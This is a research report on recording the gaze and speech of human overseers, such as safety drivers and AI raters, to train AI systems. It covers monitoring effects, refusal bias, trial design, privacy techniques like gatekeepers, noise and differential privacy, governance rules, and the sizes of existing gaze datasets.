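Research on workplace monitoring covers far more people, though it rarely involves gaze. Two meta-analyses pool the results of many such studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples totalling 17,512 people, and *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. The table gives correlations with monitoring, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

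| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as loafing | – | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These effects are small. If stress follows a bell curve in both groups, a correlation of 0.19 means that a randomly chosen monitored worker is more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 61% of the time, compared with 56% for a correlation of 0.11. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation with stress of 0.16 in real workplaces and none in laboratories. This suggests that short experiments miss some of the strain, though the difference could also arise because employers monitor stressful jobs more closely.

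Recording may change how overseers behave even if its average effect on performance is near zero. Ravid and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between monitoring and performance lies between −0.18 and 0.28 in most settings, so monitoring may help in some jobs and hurt in others. If recording made half the drivers in a fleet brake earlier and the other half later, the average would hide both changes.

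The reason for monitoring seems to make some difference to performance. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between monitoring and task performance when the purpose was safety or administration, a category that includes filming people to learn how they do a job, and −0.05 when no purpose was stated. Recording overseers to train a system would fit best in the safety and administration category, provided the company explained the purpose. But the estimates are imprecise, and Siegel and colleagues found no reliable difference between purposes.

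More invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance (−0.22), but that figure comes from only six samples. Ravid and colleagues found few studies of monitoring aimed at people's thoughts, feelings or bodies, the kind most like eye tracking.

Feedback from the monitoring system may be more stressful than the recording itself. In the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. A silent recorder might therefore disturb drivers less than one that chimes whenever they look away, but the two correlations come from different studies of different jobs. In call centers, *The Invisible Eye?* reports better call quality when monitored assessments were closer together.

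### Monitoring by people and by software

Few companies could pay people to watch 200,000 hours of video a year, so software would do most of the watching. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, ran two experiments in which students thought up ideas for a theme park during a video call. Some students believed an AI was monitoring them, and others believed a research assistant was. After three minutes, everyone received a message that they weren't producing enough ideas. They then worked alone. In the first experiment, students who believed an AI was monitoring them produced an average of 6.1 ideas during this time, compared with 8.4 for the others. In the second, which matched the conditions more closely, the averages were 6.2 and 7.7.

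These effects are medium-sized, at 0.52 and 0.43 standard deviations. The experiments had no unmonitored group, so they can't show whether the AI discouraged students or the research assistant encouraged them. Schlund and Zitek also quote a student whose exams were monitored by software: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". Gaze data from a driver who did the same would look clean but be nearly useless.

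Raveendhran and Fast (2021) found the opposite in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*. In five experiments, people accepted tracking more readily when only software was involved, because they worried less about someone judging them. The findings probably differ because people had different expectations about how the tracking results would be used. Schlund and Zitek tested this with 814 people who imagined working in a call center where a person or an algorithm analyzed their calls.

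| Purpose of the analysis | Intention to quit under an algorithm | Intention to quit under a person |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate performance | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| To help the worker improve | 4.34 | 4.55 |

Monitoring for a helpful purpose lowered people's intention to quit, scored from 1 to 7, by 0.86 points when an algorithm did the monitoring and by 0.37 points when a person did. This result agrees with the truck drivers' greater approval of cameras used for coaching, but the participants only imagined the job, which is a weak test of how they would behave in it. Ravid and colleagues found no studies that measured whether monitoring for development is less stressful in practice.

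Crowdworkers are closer to the raters who would wear trackers or switch on webcams. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 of them in Europe three times. Surveillance by algorithm was associated with lower trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more concern about privacy, and these were related to whether workers complied, changed their behavior or resisted. A rater who resists by staring at the screen for the expected time before clicking would be very hard to detect from the gaze data.

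### Three ways the record could mislead

The distortion with the best evidence is that people who are being recorded look where they should look, although all of that evidence concerns looks that might embarrass someone. No experiment here tested whether drivers check their mirrors more often because they are being recorded. They would have more reason to do so if the company scored their glances. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026) reports that a clinic timed a pharmacist's appointments and then questioned why she took so long with each patient, although she often needed interpreters. Amazon's delivery drivers complained similarly about cameras that flagged looks at side mirrors.

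**Intervening early to avoid blame.** There is no direct evidence for this, but the incentive is easy to describe. Let p be the chance of a crash if the driver waits, L the cost of a crash to the driver, and C the cost of braking unnecessarily. The driver should brake when

p > C / L

If C is 1 and L is 100, the driver brakes once the risk exceeds 1%. Suppose recording would add blame worth another 100 after a crash, because it could show that the driver saw the cyclist and waited. The threshold falls to 1/200, or 0.5%, and the driver brakes earlier and more often. If managers also use the recordings to criticize unnecessary braking, and this raises C from 1 to 3, the threshold becomes 3/200, or 1.5%. The driver then waits longer than without the recorder. Recording could therefore make drivers quicker or slower to intervene, depending on which mistakes the company punishes.

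Defensive braking would also dilute the useful cases. Suppose drivers normally intervene 50 times in 100 hours, and 10 of those interventions involve a hidden cue. If they add 25 defensive interventions, the share with a hidden cue falls from 20% to 13%. A system trained on all 75 would learn to be more cautious than the drivers think it should be. Raters could similarly reject any answer that a supervisor might later question.

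Overseers who know they are being recorded may give reasons that sound acceptable instead of their real ones. For example, a driver who brakes after daydreaming may say "I thought I saw a cyclist", and engineers could then spend days looking for a gap in the car's sensors that doesn't exist. The evidence for this is only indirect. If people adjust even their eye movements to make a good impression, they can surely adjust what they say, which is much easier to control. Analysts can check some spoken reasons against the scene video, but they can't disprove a claim about a sound or a vague feeling of danger.

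### Overseers who refuse

Refusals can distort the data even if everyone who is recorded behaves naturally. *Examining Visual Attention to Tobacco Marketing Materials Among Young Adult Smokers* (Chen-Sankey, Elhabashy and colleagues, 2023) reports a rare measured refusal rate. Of 2,023 young American smokers asked to turn on their cameras for a 90-second webcam experiment, 136 (6.7%) declined. Of the 1,887 who went ahead, 59% didn't finish. Some had unsuitable equipment and others closed the browser or ran out of time, so this figure doesn't show how many changed their minds about being recorded. Only 381 people, 19% of those asked, produced usable data.

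Black participants had 36% lower odds of finishing than white participants, after adjustment for other characteristics. Lau and Kasneci likewise found that webcam data quality varied systematically with people's behavior and devices. They cite research attributing most data loss in online studies to poor samples and participants who don't follow instructions, more than to the remote setting.

The 6.7% may be a poor guide to a workplace. Participants received full payment even if they declined, and the researchers promised not to look at the video of their faces. A safety driver, recorded for up to 2,000 hours a year, would have much more reason to object but would also risk more by doing so.

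Take the fleet of 100 drivers again, and suppose that 20 refuse. The 80 who agree intervene 1,000 times a year each. The 20 who refuse are more cautious and intervene 2,000 times each. The difference between the recorded average and the true average is

q × (a − r)

where q is the share who refuse, a the average among those who agree, and r the average among those who refuse. Here it is 0.2 × (1,000 − 2,000) = −200. The recordings show 1,000 interventions per driver, when the true figure is 1,200.

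The company can correct that figure easily, because the cars log every driver's braking whether or not anyone records their gaze. The missing reasons are a bigger problem. Suppose cyclists cause 5% of interventions among drivers who agree and 15% among those who refuse. That makes 4,000 cyclist cases with recordings and 6,000 without. Although only a fifth of the drivers refused, the company would lose recordings of 60% of the cases it most wanted to study. If only seven drivers refused, close to the refusal rate in the webcam experiment, it would still lose 31%.

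Giving extra weight to the recorded drivers who most resemble those who chose not to be recorded would help only if both groups also notice the same things. Gaze data is also missing for drivers whose eyes the equipment can't track.

### A test with the recorder switched on and off at random

A fleet could test fairly cheaply whether recording changes how often drivers intervene. A computer would randomly turn the recorder on or off for each shift. Drivers would wear the glasses on every shift, so that only the recording differed. They would also have to believe that the recorder was off when they were told it was. A light could show this, as on Wong and Stephen's dummy cameras, but removing the storage card in front of the driver would be more convincing. The car's ordinary log would count interventions in both conditions.

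The number of interventions needed in each condition is roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 / ln R)²

where R is the ratio between the two intervention rates, and 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a 10% difference, R is 1.1 and n is about 1,700. At four interventions per shift, that takes some 430 shifts in each condition. Interventions cluster on difficult routes and rainy days, so it would be wise to double this to about 1,700 shifts in total. The fleet of 100 would complete them in less than four weeks. Detecting a 5% difference would take about 14 weeks, which would also show whether the effect fades.

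A change in the intervention rate would not show whether drivers had become more attentive or more defensive. Reviewers who didn't know whether the recorder had been running could watch road video of each intervention and judge whether it was necessary. If recorded shifts contained more necessary interventions, the drivers were probably paying closer attention. If only the unnecessary ones increased, engineers would have reason to suspect defensive braking.

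The company should also test its policy on discipline. It could promise half the drivers, chosen at random, that only engineers would see their recordings, and tell the others that supervisors could see them too. This comparison would need a longer trial, because drivers differ from one another and would not believe a policy that changed every day. It would show whether banning disciplinary use improves the data as well as protecting the drivers.

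Raters would be easier to test. A platform could switch recording on and off between batches of tasks, include some answers with known errors, and compare how often raters caught the errors and how long they took with and without recording.

Such a trial can't show how drivers look around when their eyes aren't being tracked, because shifts with the recorder off produce no gaze data. The laboratory researchers solved this by recording people secretly and afterward asking for permission to use the data. An employer that did the same would risk breaking the law, and its drivers would have little reason to believe it the next time it said the recorder was off.

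## Can the recordings be made less revealing and stay useful?

A company can remove most of what a gaze recording reveals about a driver's identity and health while still keeping a record that the driver looked at the right-hand mirror before braking. But engineers are looking for things they didn't expect, so they can't always know in advance which details they will need. Removing details from a copy also does little to protect a driver's privacy if the employer keeps the original.

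### Deleting eye video and recording less often

The simplest step is to compute gaze in the glasses or the car and delete the eye video, which shows the face and the iris. A company might keep the video until the end of the shift to check the calibration, then delete it that night.

Storing a compressed summary of each eye image is a poor substitute for deletion. The software that Vimalkanth and Mitra tested identified people almost as accurately from a summary of eight numbers per image (93.2%) as from the eye images themselves. It also scored 96.7% on simulated images from a lensless camera, in which a human viewer can't recognize an eye.

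Rounding gaze to coarse directions worked better. It nearly halved the identification rate, while the average gaze error rose only from 7.14° to 7.43°. However, the estimates had little precision to lose, since an error of 7° is already about 5 m at a distance of 40 m. The company would also have to discard the remainder (the difference between the exact and rounded directions), because the software identified 62.1% of people from it alone. An engineer might well keep the remainder in a log to help correct errors.

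A company can also record fewer gaze positions per second. In *Real-Time Lightweight Gaze Privacy-Preservation Techniques Validated via Offline Gaze-Based Interaction Simulation*, Raju and Komogortsev (2025) removed gaze positions from laboratory recordings of people following a jumping dot, then tried to identify 59 of those people from the remaining data.

| Samples per second | Correctly identified |
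|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96.6% |
| 250 | 91.2% |
| 100 | 82.5% |
| 50 | 52.6% |

The typical error in locating the dot did not increase. Fifty samples a second are still enough to record a brief mirror glance, so a fleet recording 200 could switch to 50 and lose almost nothing it needs. The lower rate should also hide some signs of illness, because a saccade usually lasts less than a tenth of a second and would leave only a few samples for measuring its speed.

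A lower sampling rate is weak protection against identification, though. Raju and Komogortsev warn that the software may have failed to identify people only because it had less data, and an employer can make up for that with longer recordings. Smoothing the gaze signal gave even less protection, leaving the identification rate at 86 to 88%.

### A gatekeeper between the tracker and the engineers

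David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues (2021), in *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data*, designed a "gatekeeper", software that receives everything from the tracker and passes on only what an application needs. They had virtual-reality headsets in mind, but the design would also suit a car, since engineers who want to know whether a driver looked at the mirror don't need a stream of gaze positions.

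The gatekeeper offers three levels of detail. At the most restrictive level, the application names a rectangle and receives a list of the fixations inside it, how long each lasted, and the saccades that led into it. An application that has to react immediately can instead receive a message whenever an eye movement ends, with its position, time and type. An application receives the full stream only if it needs every gaze position, and the gatekeeper alters the stream first.

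Keeping only fixations may not protect anyone if they aren't restricted to named areas. The identification software in the study used only measurements of fixations and saccades, and it recognized 85% of 18 people who had each looked at 50 panoramic images. A list of fixations also omits pursuit, the eye movement a driver uses to follow a cyclist.

Keeping only areas of interest discards far more. For the driver in the mirror case, the whole record might be "right mirror, 0.3 seconds, ending 0.8 seconds before the brake press". It contains no pupil size or saccade speed, so it would be hard to infer an illness from it. David-John and colleagues did not test how well software could identify people from such records. A long series of these records could still show a driver's habits. When Vimalkanth and Mitra combined coarse gaze directions from 25 images, the identification rate rose from 34.0%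 to 39.9%.

A gatekeeper also can't protect gaze data that leaks by another route. Some headsets save computing power by drawing in full detail only the part of the scene the wearer is looking at. *EyeSpy* (2026) describes how an attacker can infer gaze from the effect this has on the headset's performance. This would matter for a remote operator who wears such a headset.

### What noise costs, and how attackers remove it

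David-John and colleagues tested three ways to alter the full stream for applications that need it. The table gives results for the 18 people, where a random guess would identify the right person 5.6% of the time. The last column shows the typical error in how long each person appeared to look at a marked area.

| Alteration | Correctly identified | Error in viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | – |
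| Keep every third sample | 79% | 0.006 s |
| Round positions to a grid of about 6° | 48% | 0.247 s |
| Add random noise of 10° to each position | 30% | 0.036 s |

The rounding error of about a quarter of a second is nearly as long as the whole mirror glance. It is surprising that noise of 10° did so little damage, since 10° is 7 m at a distance of 40 m. Averaging may explain it. If the noise in each estimate is independent, the noise in the average of n estimates is

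noise in the average = noise in one estimate / √n

At 60 samples a second, a fixation of a fifth of a second contains 12 estimates, and averaging them reduces 10° to 2.9°.

Someone who wants to identify people from protected gaze recordings can try to remove the protection or match it. Wilson, Ibragimov and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Gaze Data Streaming in Immersive Interactive Virtual Reality*, recorded people making sandwiches in a virtual shop for 90 seconds at a time. They protected the recordings in three ways and then tested three attacks. The first used a standard noise filter and required no knowledge of the protection. In the second, a neural network learned to undo the protection from examples of the same data before and after it was applied. In the third, the attacker knew the protection method and also applied it to recordings of known people, so that they would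 resemble the protected recordings they were compared with.

| Protection | No special attack | Noise filter | Before-and-after examples | Method known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | – | – | – |
| Random noise | 14% | 63% | 68% | 65% |
| Coarser positions | 22% | 22% | 61% | 58% |
| Smoothing | 14% | 14% | 69% | 55% |

A low identification rate is therefore weak evidence of privacy unless the researchers tested an attacker who knew about the protection. A company's own engineers would know the method and could easily obtain examples.

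Shifting every estimate in a fixation by the same amount would prevent an attacker from averaging the noise away, but engineers couldn't average it away either. A shift of 2° moves the gaze point by

40 m × tan(2°) = 1.4 m

That is enough to move the recorded gaze point from a pedestrian at the curb to someone standing next to them. Adding the 1.4° error of good tracking glasses brings the total to roughly 2.4°, or 1.7 m at the pedestrian's distance. A glance at a wing mirror would usually still be recognizable, because the mirror is 20 cm wide and 2° at that distance is only 4 cm. On a rater's screen, 2° is about 2 cm, or four lines of closely spaced text.

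*Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2025) reports a better result. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data into a short code and then rebuilds the data from it. The code keeps the general course of an eye movement but loses some personal detail, and the researchers added noise to it to hide more. Identification among 105 people fell from 81.9% to 34.3% with compression alone and to 10.5% with the strongest noise. The researchers retrained the identification software on protected data each time, so these figures are more trustworthy than those from a test against an unprepared attacker.

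The strongest setting moved gaze positions by about 1°, or 0.7 m at a distance of 40 m, and blurred small fixations and brief saccades. A glance from the road to a mirror should still be detectable because it is a large movement, but the researchers only tested whether the data could predict where the eye would go next, not whether it could identify what people looked at. People could still be identified more often than the 1% expected from guessing, so some identifying information remained. Some of it probably comes from timing, such as a person's reaction time, which the method doesn't change.

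Other data recorded at the same time can undo the protection. *Toward Multimodal Privacy in XR* (Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found that protecting gaze and body movements separately often fails, while a carefully chosen combination of protections cut identification from 80.3% to 26.3%. Tracking glasses have a similar weakness, because the scene video moves with the driver's head and so reveals head movements.

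### Group statistics and differential privacy

Engineers may sometimes need only a total, such as the number of drivers who looked at the right-hand mirror before braking at a junction. Exact totals can still expose someone. If the count is 60 with a new driver included and 59 without, anyone who sees both figures knows that the new driver looked at the mirror.

Differential privacy limits this kind of exposure. Let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ only in one person's records, and let M be a procedure that adds random noise before releasing a result. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

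Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Including one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.1, so the result reveals almost nothing about any one person. At ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148, which is very weak protection.

One driver can change the junction count by at most 1, so a standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1.4/ε. At ε = 1, a true count of 60 would usually come out between about 58 and 62, close enough to show that the junction deserves attention. At ε = 0.1, the typical error would be 14 drivers.

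Differential privacy works much less well for explaining a single intervention. If engineers ask whether a particular driver looked at the mirror before a particular brake press, and the protection covers that answer, a differentially private answer at ε = 1 is right at most 73% of the time. Raising this to 99% requires ε = 4.6. The ε values add up over repeated answers, so a driver with 1,000 interventions a year would soon have no meaningful protection.

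Gaze studies have mostly applied differential privacy to broader questions. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* tested it on 20 people and prevented software from recognizing them or telling their gender, while other software could still tell what type of document they were reading. David-John and colleagues cite a system that protected a live gaze stream and reduced identification to chance. But that system was designed to hide where people looked relative to areas of interest, which is what engineers would want to know about a driver.

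The standard methods also assume that measurements at different moments are independent, but where a person looks depends heavily on where they were looking a moment earlier. *Differential Privacy for Eye Tracking with Temporal Correlations* (2020) explains that these correlations weaken the protection over time and proposes ways to reduce them before adding noise.

A less demanding alternative is k-anonymity, which makes each person's record indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. *Privacy-preserving datasets of eye-tracking samples with applications in XR*, by David-John, Butler and Jain, compared it with differential privacy. According to *Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking* (2026), which summarizes this research, k-anonymity preserved the most accuracy for predicting gaze. But it can lose a hidden cue, because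 if only one driver saw the cyclist, blending that driver's record with nine others would probably erase the glance.

### Changing the voice or deleting it

A company can alter a driver's voice so that the words remain but the speaker is harder to recognize. *LiveAnon* (2026) presents a system that does this while the person is speaking, so a car could alter speech before storing it. In the tests, the system made every speaker sound like the same stranger.

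*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) explains how a leading competition scores systems that alter voices to hide speakers' identities. An attacker runs named recordings through the same alteration tool, then compares the results with the unnamed recordings. The score is the attacker's equal error rate, so a higher rate means better protection, up to 50%.

These scores depend heavily on the attacker. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to break systems from the 2024 competition. The best attacks lowered the equal error rate by 25 to 44% relative to the standard attack. If a system had held the standard attacker to 40%, for example, a better one could have reached between 22% and 30%. Attackers still do much better on unaltered voices, where the rate is roughly 1%, but 22 to 30% is well short of anonymity. *LiveAnon* reports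 its results separately under the competition's 2024 and 2026 rules because the 2026 attacker is stronger and the numbers are not comparable.

The competition also rewards systems that preserve emotion in the voice. A fleet operator that wants to know what the driver saw doesn't need emotion preserved, and a flatter voice would make it harder to infer the driver's emotions unlawfully.

Transcribing speech in the car and deleting the audio removes the speaker's voice. It also removes other sounds, such as a car horn, unless the software labels them. If the software transcribes "bike" as "bright", nobody can check the transcript against the recording.

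A speaker can still be identified from the wording of a transcript. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025), in *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, built a program that compares the words, sentences and style of two transcripts to estimate whether they come from the same person. It did best when the researchers controlled the topics of conversation most strictly, so it wasn't relying only on what people talked about. Transcription errors don't reliably protect speakers either. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) reports that programs trained on accurate transcripts do not work well on automatic ones, but an attacker could train on automatic transcripts instead.

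*Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (2025) proposes having a language model paraphrase the transcript to remove the speaker's style. But paraphrasing could also hide a driver's doubt, which engineers need to know about, by changing "I thought I saw a cyclist" to "There was a cyclist".

Drivers' remarks are shorter than the conversations in this research, so each one is harder to attribute. But 1,000 of them a year would be easier to attribute when taken together. The company could reduce each remark to a few fields, such as "cyclist, right rear, uncertain", and delete the sentence. That would remove nearly all of the driver's style, along with any phone call the microphone picked up.

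### A cue that nobody listed

A company that discards more of its recordings has to know more beforehand about what it is looking for. Someone has to list the areas of interest in advance, or software has to detect the objects, and either method may miss a hidden cue.

A driver approaching a junction might see a speeding van reflected in a shop window and brake. If the list of areas has "mirror", "pedestrian" and "vehicle" but not "reflection", the gatekeeper would record a look at a building. Engineers would have no reason to connect that look with the braking, and the gaze positions and video that could have shown them what the driver saw would be gone.

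The mirror case is easier because any sensible list of gaze targets would include mirrors. The label "right mirror" doesn't identify what the driver saw there, but the driver's one-word explanation, "cyclist", does. Using labels for raters also loses little information, because a webcam can't show much more than which answer they were reading. If a rater looks something up in another tab, the glance could be labelled "outside the task" without recording the page, and the rater could paste in the source.

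One remedy for drivers is to add an "other" category to the list. When the last fixation before an intervention fell on nothing listed, the car would save a few seconds of video with the gaze point marked. If 5% of the fleet's 100,000 yearly interventions were in this category, ten-second clips of them would total 14 hours, compared with 833 hours for half-minute clips of every intervention. A small group of analysts could watch each clip, describe the cue and delete the video. If reflections kept turning up, they would add "reflection" to the list.

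This method would miss the shop window if the software confidently labeled it "building". To reduce that risk, the company could also save clips for a random 2% of the interventions with a listed label, about 1,900 more clips, or five hours. It could also let drivers request a clip when they say something the label doesn't explain. Some cues would still be missed. Recording a few volunteers in full for several weeks before drawing up the list would help too, although their routes may not include every kind of surprise.

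The clips themselves aren't anonymous, because they can show pedestrians and license plates, and the schedule reveals who was driving. Blurring faces would protect pedestrians but could also hide a cue, such as a child looking the wrong way before stepping off the curb.

### When the employer holds the original

Most of these methods assume the danger comes from someone who receives the data. David-John and colleagues trust the company that runs the eye tracker and try to stop outside applications from recognizing the people using it. Their example is a worker who attends union meetings anonymously in virtual reality while their employer tries to match the gaze data with recordings made at work. This protection would help the worker only if the employer didn't control it.

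A safety driver's employer normally has the original recording, knows how it was altered and keeps the shift schedule. An altered copy may protect the driver's privacy from a contractor or a thief, but not from a manager who can open the original.

Even if the company deletes the original video, managers could still use the gaze data to discipline drivers. A manager who wants to know how long a driver looked down would find a table of where the driver looked, and for how long, more convenient than hours of video. The company could merge the phone, lap and console into a single area called "inside the car", and save labels only for the moments around interventions. A manager could then no longer count looks at a phone over a shift, but could still see that the driver had looked away just before braking.

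Drivers can't protect themselves by being careful about where they look, as they might with what they say. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Extended Reality Technology & Data Flows* points out that some of the behavior behind eye-tracking data is unconscious, and that organizations could draw inferences from the data, accurate or not. Workers therefore also need rules about who may use the recordings and for what.

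**Retention.** The company could automatically delete raw recordings after a fixed period, such as 30 days. This is the only one of these rules that also limits outsiders, because police and courts aren't bound by a contract with the drivers but can't seize recordings that have been deleted. Deletion can also destroy evidence in a driver's favor, so drivers should be able to put a hold on a clip. After a crash, the company may be legally required to keep everything.

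The engineers who use the recordings should not report to the people who supervise drivers, and a log should record who opens each file. A stronger safeguard would be to give the originals to an outside custodian chosen jointly with the drivers' union. The 2026 study on garbled circuits describes a technique for comparing gaze records without revealing them, which might let engineers search for similar glances without seeing the originals.

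Drivers and raters should be able to see and correct their own records, for example when webcam data wrongly shows that a rater skipped a sentence.

A contractual ban on using the recordings for discipline needs a consequence, for example that the company can't rely on them in a dismissal hearing. Without one, a new manager could ignore the promise that persuaded drivers to take part.

Employers have a strong objection to an absolute ban. If an engineer sees a driver watching television at the wheel and says nothing, someone could die. The company can address most of that concern with a separate attention alarm that warns the driver immediately and doesn't use the training archive. The contract could also allow engineers to report an immediate danger, provided it defines the danger narrowly, requires them to tell the driver, and lets the union review each report. Without those limits, a manager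 could call almost any downward glance a danger.

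## How much overseer gaze and speech can be collected in practice?

The largest public datasets of people's gaze during everyday activities contain a few hundred hours of recordings, while companies collect millions of hours of ordinary first-person video. Cost, privacy and a shortage of buyers for gaze data each explain part of the difference. A company that only wants to find out what its safety drivers react to could manage with a few thousand hours, which 100 drivers work in one or two weeks.

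### Existing collections

Zhang and colleagues recorded 117 hours of play for *Atari-HEAD*. Gaze recordings from real roads are much shorter. For *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2018), Palazzi, Abati and colleagues put tracking glasses on eight drivers and released 74 five-minute recordings, about six hours in total.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, collected gaze data in a laboratory because dangerous moments are too rare on the road. They tracked the eyes of 45 people who watched 1,232 ten-second clips of drivers braking. The viewers imagined that they were driving instructors and pressed a key whenever they would have warned the student. This task is close to a safety driver's job, except that missing a danger had no consequences.

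In robotics, Ishida and colleagues recorded 16 people for up to three hours each, including practice. The largest collections cover everyday life. *Nymeria*, by Ma, Ye and colleagues (2024), has 300 hours of recordings from 264 people wearing glasses that track gaze. *Ego4D*, by Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2022), has 3,670 hours of first-person video from 931 people, but gaze for only about 45 of those hours.

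Two studies have tracked the eyes of people judging chatbot answers. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) had 24 people in a laboratory read pairs of answers and choose the better one. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recruited online workers who questioned chatbots about unfamiliar topics and rated the answers in front of their own webcams. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) extends this research to people choosing between AI images.

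All of these collections are much smaller than those of paid first-person video. The startup Memories.ai says its network recorded over a million hours in one month (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

| Activity | People | Amount | Device | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 4 | 117 hours | Laboratory tracker | Zhang and colleagues |
| Driving on real roads | 8 | 6 hours | Tracking glasses | Palazzi and colleagues |
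| Watching videos of braking | 45 | 3.4 hours of video | Laboratory tracker | Xia and colleagues |
| Demonstrating tasks for robots | 16 | At most 48 hours | Tracking glasses, VR headset | Ishida and colleagues |
| Everyday life, with gaze | 264 | 300 hours | Tracking glasses | Ma and colleagues |
| Everyday life, mostly without gaze | 931 | 3,670 hours | Wearable cameras | Grauman and colleagues |
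| Comparing chatbot answers | 24 | 30 prompts each | Desktop tracker | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues |
| Questioning chatbots and rating answers | 59 | 1,336 questions | Workers' webcams | Chang and colleagues |
| Paid work and chores, without gaze | – | Over 1 million hours | Wearable cameras | Shao |

Test fleets drive for far more hours than anyone has recorded with an eye tracker. Companies testing in California reported about 5.1 million miles with a safety driver in the year to November 2022. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 255,000 hours, more than 40,000 times the six hours of eye-tracking data from real roads. For raters, the two chatbot studies have usable data from 83 people, while Outlier alone has over 900,000 freelancers.

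The gap is probably smaller for eye video, since test cars normally carry a camera that films the driver. Companies don't publish those recordings, and outsiders can't tell how many are good enough to estimate gaze.

Speech is easier to record because most cameras have a microphone. About 2,500 hours of *Ego4D* have sound. Getting people to explain themselves takes more effort, but some companies already pay for it. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) describes jobs advertised by Instawork, a US staffing company, that pay 25,000 rupees a month. The workers follow a list of kitchen tasks in a rented apartment and narrate their actions. A safety driver's explanation would be harder to get, because nobody can script a reaction to an unexpected cyclist.

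### Why gaze collections are small

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues write that gaze data are hard to collect in laboratories because the equipment is expensive and the recordings raise privacy concerns. Labeling the recordings can also take longer than making them. Ishida and colleagues spent about six hours per participant marking the cutlery, its destination and the hand or gripper in the video. For 16 people, that is about 96 hours, at least twice as long as the sessions themselves.

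Webcams avoid the cost of a laboratory, but Chang and colleagues removed 24 of their 83 workers after checking the gaze data and the workers' written summaries. 27 people did 80% of the tasks. An ethics board approved the study, the workers consented, and the researchers stored no video. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse and eye movements without asking.

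These obstacles would not stop a large company that badly wanted gaze data. Recording a fleet costs roughly 7% of its drivers' pay, excluding the cost of analyzing the video. Weak demand is therefore an important part of the explanation, and the same webcam study shows why demand may be weak among chatbot developers.

Chang and colleagues trained software to predict which of two answers a worker preferred. From the text alone, it was right at most 56% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62.7% when mouse movements were added to the text, 60.9% when gaze was added, and 64.2% when both were. Chance could explain the 1.5 points that gaze added to mouse movements. The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small language models, and another AI model scored their answers from 1 to 10. Training with mouse data improved the average score by 0.35 points, but using both mouse and gaze improved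 it by only 0.19, apparently because the prediction software had learned from errors in the webcam data.

Any website can log mouse movements without a camera or calibration, so a developer who only wants to predict preferences has little reason to buy gaze data. Gaze helped more with short answers, though, which people can read without touching the mouse, and a better tracker might change the result.

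Robot developers have also made progress without gaze data. *EasyMimic* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on ordinary video of people's hands, using equipment that cost less than $300. People could record 7 to 12 demonstrations a minute by hand, compared with two or fewer by controlling the robot remotely. Trained on both kinds of demonstration, the robot averaged 0.88 out of 1 on four tasks, compared with 0.51 when trained on 20 remote-controlled demonstrations alone.

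Nvidia trained its robot model GR00T 2 on over 400,000 hours of first-person video, along with other data. Average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% without the first-person video to 70% with all of it, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Huxiu. Memories.ai's chief executive told Shao that customers increasingly want more varied workplaces, tasks and camera angles. Developers also ask for footage from the wrist, which shows exactly when a hand touches an object.

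None of this tests how useful gaze is for finding hidden cues, because when someone puts a toy duck in a bowl, everything that matters is in front of the camera.

### What people earn by recording themselves

Memories.ai's camera weighs less than 45 grams and clips to a mount on the head, chest or wrist. The company hopes to have more than 10 million hours of footage by March 2027. In China, the retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years from up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours per person if all 600,000 take part. Recruiting many people for a short time is evidently easier than recording a few for years, and it gives developers more varied footage.

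The pay is low. A seamstress interviewed by 易 earned an extra 10 yuan (about $1.40) for each hour she wore a camera at her usual job. A Chinese crowdwork platform advertised up to 45 yuan an hour, but its basic rate was 20 yuan, and it paid only for footage that passed inspection. When the reporter recorded half an hour of chores, the platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan.

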